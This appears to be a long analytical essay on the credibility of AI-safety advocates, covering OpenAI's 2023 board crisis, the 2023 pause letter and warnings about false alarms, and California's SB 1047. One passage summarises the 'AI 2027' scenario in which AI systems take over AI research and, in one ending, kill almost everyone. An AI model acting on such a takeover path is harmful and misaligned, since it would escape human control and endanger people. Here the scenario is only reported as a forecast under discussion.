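Accounts differed on how many of the directors were effective altruists. OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that none were. Semafor, in *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), counted three with deep ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz, which also supported her Georgetown centre. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, one of effective altruism's central charities. The case for including D'Angelo was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook,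 sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and had similar worries about AI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely rejected both counts in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Lovely agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA and called OpenAI's denial false. But none of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one. Toner had been mentioned on the EA Forum 87 times, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo never.

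### The five days

Sutskever began the effort to remove Altman. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered it for at least a year but had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departure of several directors created that majority. When Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, they asked for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

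On Friday 17 November the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. Three other employees, including the director of research, also quit that day, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

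Murati tried to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, because he feared the company would otherwise collapse. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back.

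Altman and Bret Taylor, a software executive, announced the new arrangements on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor became chairman, the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

### An explanation nobody supplied

The board gave the public one reason for firing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and offered no example. The same announcement emphasized OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. People who knew the directors mainly for their worries about AI could conclude that the board had seen something dangerous or wanted to slow the company down.

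Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and thought the debacle would very likely make EA even less popular. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

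The board explained so little about its decision that it failed to persuade even Murati, its main source. She thought Altman had deceived her and others, and most of Sutskever's screenshots came from her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that she still wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

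Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. That reason for secrecy no longer applied after the firing. Specific examples might have exposed Murati as the source, which could explain some of the later silence.

The harm the board did itself by saying so little fits Morris's model of an adviser whom people suspect of bias. Many people would have expected directors who feared AI to dismiss the head of the fastest-moving AI company, with or without good grounds. Since they had no evidence to examine, people judged the directors' motives.

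### Blame for effective altruism

Semafor called the episode EA's second major crisis in a year. Its writer argued that the movement was detached from practical expertise and that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". An early report had suggested that the directors acted without consulting lawyers or communications staff. Semafor thought this insularity extended to AI safety generally, which had developed separately from older groups working on bias and privacy.

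Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to EA-linked groups, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He said the world should not rely on such schemes working as intended. Semafor presented his remarks as a backer doubting whether EA ideas should run companies. They are also an argument for regulation, since a company's voluntary rules may not survive a conflict with its investors and staff.

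Lovely accepted that the board had botched the firing but thought blaming EA was a stretch. Two of the four directors who fired Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, had co-founded companies worth billions and held senior posts in them. Lovely doubted that two effective altruists had made them act like inexperienced directors. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the firing had derailed a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. EA, which had earlier been criticized for trusting Bankman-Fried, was now being blamed for an attempt to restrain a chief executive.

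Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey of EA members, which opened less than three weeks after the board agreed to reinstate Altman, found satisfaction only slightly lower than just after the FTX collapse. The survey cannot show how much of this small drop was due to the OpenAI crisis, and it did not cover the investors, engineers and officials who had watched the board fail.

### What came out in 2024

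The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. It found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not led to the decision. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

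These findings contradicted the story of a safety takeover, but they came four months later, in a document whose main news was that the new board had full confidence in Altman. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

OpenAI never published a full report of the review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes later reporting by *The New Yorker* that many current and former employees were shocked by the lack of disclosure, and that some board members thought questions about the review might require another investigation.

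In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team together, left OpenAI. The company had set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and dissolved it after they left. The same month Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former staff from the promises. The agreements had made former employees' silence weak evidence that nothing was wrong for anyone judging the old board.

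That month, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and Toner went on a podcast and gave some of the examples that the board had withheld in November.

By September 2024 OpenAI was planning to free itself from the nonprofit's control, and few of its founders remained. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that many people now thought the old board "100% vindicated" in its fear that Altman would abandon the nonprofit mission. He added that it was a shame the board had not explained its concerns clearly at the time. The restructuring could support that fear, but the board had publicly accused Altman only of a lack of candour.

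### What the jury decided

Much of the remaining evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and the next year he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit's mission. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and as much as $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

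Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal.

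The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman, which was never one of Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers used the firing as evidence of Altman's character, and a victory for Musk would not have settled whether the board was right. The trial did not test the board's fears about AI either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the technology's dangers.

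### Were the board's concerns sound?

Witnesses at the trial supplied much of the detail that the old board's complaint had lacked. Toner testified that the firing had no single cause, and that the directors had seen a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). For example, she said, they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). When a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." According to The Standard, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others.

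Six weeks before the verdict, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people connected to Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found an accumulation of small episodes rather than a single decisive piece of evidence. Some were trivial, such as an apparent boast about being a table tennis champion, but others concerned safety. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review.

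Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted the misunderstandings. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest.

There were also fewer independent sources of evidence than accusers. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One accusation was that Altman had misrepresented whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed Murati, so on several points his memo adds little independent support to her testimony.

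Farrow and Marantz add sources that do not depend on her. They obtained notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and who had reached a similar conclusion about Altman. Amodei, Murati and Sutskever all went on to found AI companies, so they may gain from Altman's troubles. But Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so evidence that damaged the company could have cost him a lot of money.

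The complaint about Altman's candour now looks well supported. Whether it justified dismissal is a matter of judgement, and WilmerHale's finding that the board could fire him but did not have to is compatible with either answer. Its finding that product safety was not the cause is harder to reconcile with the episodes about safety reviews. The finding and the episodes are consistent if the directors objected more to depending on Altman for information than to any product. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety tests cannot oversee safety, even if every product released so far has been harmless.

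### Did the board act competently?

The old board's critics and sympathisers largely agree that it handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Farrow, whose reporting supported many of the board's complaints about Altman, said it had not done well strategically.

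Sutskever's memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but in his deposition he recalled no discussion with them about doing so. Asked why he had not approached those people himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. He said that by 2025 he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of the board's legal duty, because a nonprofit set up to make AGI safe might in some circumstances do more good by closing. Sutskever could imagine such circumstances, though he did not think they existed then. But the answer made matters worse with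 the executives, who had shares and staff to think about, because it confirmed their fears about what the directors would accept.

The directors had some reason to move fast on the day. If Altman was as persuasive as his colleagues reported, advance notice would have given him time to organise, as he did once he knew. But this does not excuse the lack of interviews beforehand, or of a prepared explanation for staff and investors.

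### Influence inside and outside OpenAI

The safety movement clearly lost direct influence inside OpenAI when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up three of the six seats on the board that controlled the company. In March 2024 the board added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony lawyer and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, and she left.

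It is less clear how much of the later decline in safety work resulted from the failed firing. Campbell had watched OpenAI become more commercial over several years. The superalignment team's history also suggests that safety staff had less influence before November 2023 than they appeared to. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1% to 2%. When Leike complained, Murati told him the commitment had never been realistic. Commercial pressure might have ended safety projects like superalignment even if the board had never fired Altman.

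Still, the firing largely removed a source of influence that had not depended on anyone's approval. Before it, Altman had to consider that the directors might dismiss him. Afterwards, it was clear that staff, investors and Microsoft could reverse a dismissal within days. The board had the same legal power as before, but its threat to use that power was far less credible.

Outside OpenAI, the evidence is mostly impressionistic. Farrow thought Altman had used the crisis to argue more broadly that safety-mindedness had no place in a race with so much money at stake, and said safety had fallen out of favour in Silicon Valley and Washington. But by 2026 investment in AI had grown enormously and a new administration hostile to regulation had taken office, so the board's failure was at most one cause among several. Lawmakers had remained receptive to safety arguments in the meantime. California's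 legislature passed an AI safety bill by a wide margin nine months after the firing.

OpenAI's lawyers continued to draw attention to the association with EA. In 2025, one of them questioned Sutskever about Toner's time at Open Philanthropy and then about its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, the co-founder of Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever was only vaguely aware of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. The lawyer used these questions to present Toner as part of a network with an interest in a competitor, and the merger talks made that easier to believe.

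### Being right and being trusted

By the summer of 2026 far more people had reason to believe the old board's complaint about Altman than in November 2023, but there is little sign that this restored trust in the people who had made it. The trial damaged Altman's reputation, but people could doubt him without thinking better of Toner or McCauley. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* concluded that the case had strengthened a public fear that money, power and personal rivalries drove the people building AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI risk advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told the outlet, "It's power." That fear is useful to advocates of regulation, who may have gained from it, but it does not show that they could run an AI company better.

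Musk was also a problematic messenger for the former directors' best evidence, which reached the public as part of his case against Altman, a fellow billionaire. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission while he owned a competitor.

The board lost trust mainly because of how it carried out the firing, and later evidence did not make its conduct look any better. Suppose a founder is deciding whether to give safety-minded directors the power to dismiss her (the numbers here are invented). She thinks there is a 50% chance that their reasons for using it would be sound and, independently, an 80% chance that they could use it without wrecking the company. The chance of both is 40%. After following the OpenAI case, she raises the first figure to 80% and cuts the second to 30%, which lowers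 the chance of both to 24%. She is now less willing to give the directors this power, even though she has more confidence in their judgement about chief executives.

Other audiences may judge this differently. A legislator can accept Toner's evidence that voluntary oversight failed without believing that she can manage a boardroom, and a clumsy firing may even make that evidence more persuasive. AI researchers who left OpenAI over safety may have come to trust the former directors more. Investors and employees, whose money and jobs the board had put at risk, had the most reason to remember how it acted and the most say over who would sit on the next board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, observed in the first days of the trial that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, but that its new members were pressing for investor returns and another dramatic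 dismissal was unlikely.

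## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of crying wolf

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight months before its board fired Sam Altman, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Many people with worries about AI similar to the board's signed it. No company paused, and more powerful models followed without a catastrophe. Critics accused the letter's supporters of crying wolf. On this view, raising an early alarm had reduced the trust that the movement would need when it raised a later one.

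### What FLI asked for, and who signed

FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. FLI also asked for longer-term reforms, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm caused by AI.

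The EA Forum post *FLI open letter* lists prominent signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff consulted Bengio and Russell on the text, but most signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. FLI now counts 31,810 signatures.

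*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the number of signatures on the pause letter above 50,000 within two months. The Future of Life Institute's checks on signatures may explain why counts differ, since pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The letter was therefore more alarming than the views of many who signed it, and readers who assumed that every signatory agreed with all of it overestimated how many experts feared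 an apocalyptic outcome.

FLI thought the letter had added to momentum for regulation, and pointed to UNESCO, which used it to press governments on AI ethics. In 2025 FLI published another statement, seeking a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. FLI's site shows 134,015 signatures, four times as many as for the pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates among them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2023 letter had exhausted the movement's credibility, although AI had become a much bigger public issue by then and signing a statement takes little effort.

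### A request is different from a forecast

The pause letter contains no dated forecast of disaster. FLI posed its most alarming ideas as questions, such as whether people should build minds that might eventually replace them. The letter's firmest prediction was that AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruptions, especially to democracy. In the FAQs, FLI assumed that AI able to match people at almost any task would come sooner than many expected, but said it might be wrong.

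A precaution can be worth taking against something that probably won't happen, but critics often infer a forecast from the letter's request for a pause. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month pause costs $200 billion and a catastrophe $100 trillion. The pause is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should sign the letter even though they expect no catastrophe. This assumes that the pause would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the threshold would be 2%, and the same person should refuse.

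A sceptic could therefore attack the letter more effectively by asking what six months would achieve than by pointing out that humanity has survived. Still, people seldom ask governments to step in over a 1% risk, and readers who saw the words "immediately" and "moratorium" could reasonably conclude that FLI thought the danger was close.

### The charge and the replies

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, made the charge of crying wolf at a conference in December 2024. He thought people were starting to discount the warnings because new AI systems kept being released without ending the world. Another panellist, the investor Sarah Guo, compared the warnings to old fears about trains and electricity. That comparison is weak, because Victorian doctors worried that rail travel might drive passengers mad, a far smaller harm than human extinction.

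Some people inside the movement had anticipated Roose's point in mid-2023, when leading scientists, chief executives and politicians were suddenly discussing extinction. They thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. They feared that by about 2028 the public would have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms, the panic of 2023 would look foolish, and politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be unwilling to do so again just as the danger became real. They advised advocates to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms such as discrimination, because those researchers might soon seem to have been right.

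Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by then that nobody would find the early warnings silly. Progress since 2023 has been fast enough to support this reply. But part of the worry remains, because people who get help from a very capable product every day may conclude that capable AI is safe.

By early 2025 defenders of the movement were pointing out that its accusers never cited a specific forecast of catastrophe that had failed. One defender asked for examples on Twitter and received none that qualified, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. There was, however, a record of badly chosen thresholds. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had proposed that strict rules for potentially catastrophic models should start at 10^23 training operations, a level that existing models had already passed. Such a rule makes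 its proponents look as if they misjudged the danger, even though it isn't a prediction.

The movement disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted advocates to stress their uncertainty whenever they gave a date. Others thought that politicians do not act urgently on hedged statements, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts, whose opinion they thought mattered less now than that of voters and officials. One of them put the chance of doom at about 90% and wanted to say so, because many people seem willing to gamble on a 10% chance of extinction. The two sides' demands were partly compatible, since saying "90%" both states a probability and gives an urgent warning. The choice is harder for an advocate who believes the chance is 10% and is tempted to sound as alarmed as someone who believes it is 90%.

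### Why a warning is hard to score

One uneventful outcome is weak evidence against a warning. Suppose one source puts the risk of a disaster at 10% and another at 1%, and no disaster happens. The first source had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 11 to 10. It would take about 24 uneventful cases to make the odds ten to one. A single disaster would shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the first source. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so people can only ever see such warnings fail or remain unresolved.

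Successful prevention also looks like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored dates with two-digit years, and when little went wrong on 1 January, many people decided the problem had been imaginary. But an evacuation that proves unnecessary need not be discrediting. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe. The feared eruption never came, and later reviewers still judged the evacuation justified. The article also warns that people stop complying with alerts fastest when they mistake them for yes-or-no predictions.

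OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows how a warning can come to be seen as crying wolf. In February 2019 the company published a small version of the text generator but held back the full one because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite GPT-2 as a harmless model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release, and they make the company's fear sound far worse than spam and fake news. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any misuse.

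*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is at greater risk of being accused of crying wolf than the pause letter. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people by the end of the year, and in one of two endings they kill almost everyone around 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought a later date was more likely than not. Few people will remember that distinction if 2027 passes without these advances, because the year is in the title. But the dates also give readers something to check, which the pause letter did not.

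### What happens after false alarms about the weather

Weather forecasters have much more experience with false alarms. About three in four US tornado warnings are not followed by a confirmed tornado, and researchers have tested whether this leads people to ignore later warnings.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on whether false alarms cause people to discount later warnings. In the experiment, 2,000 UK residents played ten rounds in which they could pay for protection against extreme weather out of 500 points worth real money. Some were randomly assigned forecasts that gave a false alarm in nearly half the rounds, compared with about one in seven for the control group. When a warning came in the last round, the false-alarm group offered 305 points on average and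 the control group 330, a small difference of 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations. The effect did not fade, as false alarms in the first rounds reduced the final offer about as much as recent ones. Participants whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons offered more, 349 points.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment about salting roads before a freeze, in which LeClerc and Joslyn found that false alarms had a moderate effect. Participants followed the advice less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were.

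Studies of real warnings disagree:

- Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US regions and found 12% to 29% more tornado deaths for each standard deviation of extra false alarms.
- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people soon after tornado warnings. Each extra percentage point of false alarms in a county went with about 2% lower odds of taking protective action. They urged caution about the result.
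- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and what people did.
- Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found that 419 people in Japan were no less likely to act in a storm if they thought false alarms were common.
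- *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people elsewhere in Japan, found that those who thought so were less likely to evacuate.

People also misjudge how often warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the actual figure averaged about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the rate where they lived. Many felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came. An accusation of crying wolf may therefore depend less on how many alarms were false than on who counts them and publicizes the count.

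The experiments give some support to stating probabilities. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, the stated probability affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two further experiments in which people trusted warnings with probabilities more than warnings without them.

This suggests that AI safety advocates would lose some trust after a few false alarms, but not most of it. The comparison with tornado warnings is loose, however. People find out within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, they already know that tornadoes exist, and few of them think the weather service wants to regulate their business. Sheltering takes a household a few minutes, while a pause would cost AI companies a great deal of money, which gives them a reason to publicise every alarm that looks false.

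### The record up to December 2026

The table covers eight prominent warnings. Two came true, two did not, and four are still open.

| Warning | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models after GPT-4 may be able to carry out complex plans (quoted by Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) | Came true. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. |
| Chatbots may mislead or harm ordinary users (FLI, 2023) | Came true. In March 2026 Florida's governor had state agencies work with FLI on a form for reporting such harms. |
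| People may use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text (OpenAI, 2019) | Did not come true by the full release, as far as OpenAI could tell. |
| Models above 10^23 training operations may threaten humanity if badly misaligned (The Future Society, 2023) | Did not come true. Many such models are in use. |
| AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption (FLI, 2023) | Open, with no date. US unemployment is still low. |
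| AI will surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 2023) | Open until 2043. |
| AI will far surpass people by the end of 2027 (*AI 2027*, 2025) | Open for another year. |
| The alarm of 2023 will look foolish by about 2028 (people within the movement, 2023) | Open. Rapid progress has made it less likely. |

The even score means little, because these are well-known warnings and not a random sample. The two that came true were the easiest to make. FLI's FAQs already mentioned a man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and planning was an obvious next step for GPT-4's successors. The two that missed tied a danger to a particular model or size of model, so they could be disproved quickly. Neither of the warnings that came true concerned a catastrophe, so they are evidence that people in the movement understand where the technology is going, but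 much weaker evidence that it will end badly.

*AI 2027* reaches its deadline first. In 2025, one defender of the movement conceded that critics could fairly say the whole movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not arrive within ten years. That would test whether such an AI arrives, but not whether it is dangerous. If it arrives by 2035 and does no harm, advocates and critics will still disagree about whether there was ever a danger.

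## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed its veto

The Future of Life Institute had asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not pause. Less than a year later, on 7 February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a more modest measure, Senate Bill 1047, which would have let companies keep training larger models if they took precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. The case is unusually informative about credibility because two bills on one subject went to the same governor, with a bitter public fight in between.

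### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The computing threshold was a thousand times the one the Future Society had proposed in 2023. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and publish a safety protocol. The developer could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

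SB 1047 would have required developers to have outside auditors check their compliance every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Large data centres would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also included whistleblower protections, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

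Wiener's office called the bill "light touch" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, called it sweeping in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto. He pointed out that people had argued about liability but hardly discussed the checks on data-centre customers. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) saw less novelty in the liability rules because tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care.

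### Sponsors, opponents and votes

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of a research group founded by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Encode Justice was a youth organisation started by teenagers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no roots in AI safety, contributed the CalCompute provision. *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander recounted the campaign from the supporters' side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources.

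By that account, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic supported it after Wiener had adopted some of its suggestions. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against it. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. OpenAI also wanted Congress to act instead. Wiener told CalMatters (2024) that he would probably not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, but that Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from the TikTok ban.

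Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory gives the official votes. The Senate passed the first version by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. Press releases and news stories from that week have slightly different totals, such as 29 to 9 in the Senate, apparently because they came out before the record was final. Wiener weakened the bill between the two Senate votes, yet the number of senators against it rose from one to nine. The summer's lobbying is one possible reason, though some senators may have paid little attention to the bill in May.

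### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He argued that any such law had to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

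In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of what advocates most wanted officials to believe. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. This is modest evidence of what he believed, because a governor has reasons to be polite about the aims of a bill his own party has just passed. But he did not have to say it, and a politician who found the whole subject embarrassing would probably have written something else.

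Supporters thought Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were a pretext. Alexander doubted that anybody really opposed the bill for exempting small models, since opponents had demanded that exemption. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed pressure from investors, among them Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor who reportedly lobbied against the bill. If they were right, the advocates lost because they had less money and fewer allies, and the veto is weak evidence of whether Newsom believed them. But the evidence for this account is second-hand and comes from people who were angry about losing.

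### Jail, shares and science fiction

Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, claimed that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim was false, but it distorted a real provision. Earlier drafts of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), made developers certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A founder could have faced prosecution for knowingly lying in that certificate, but not for failing to foresee a misuse.

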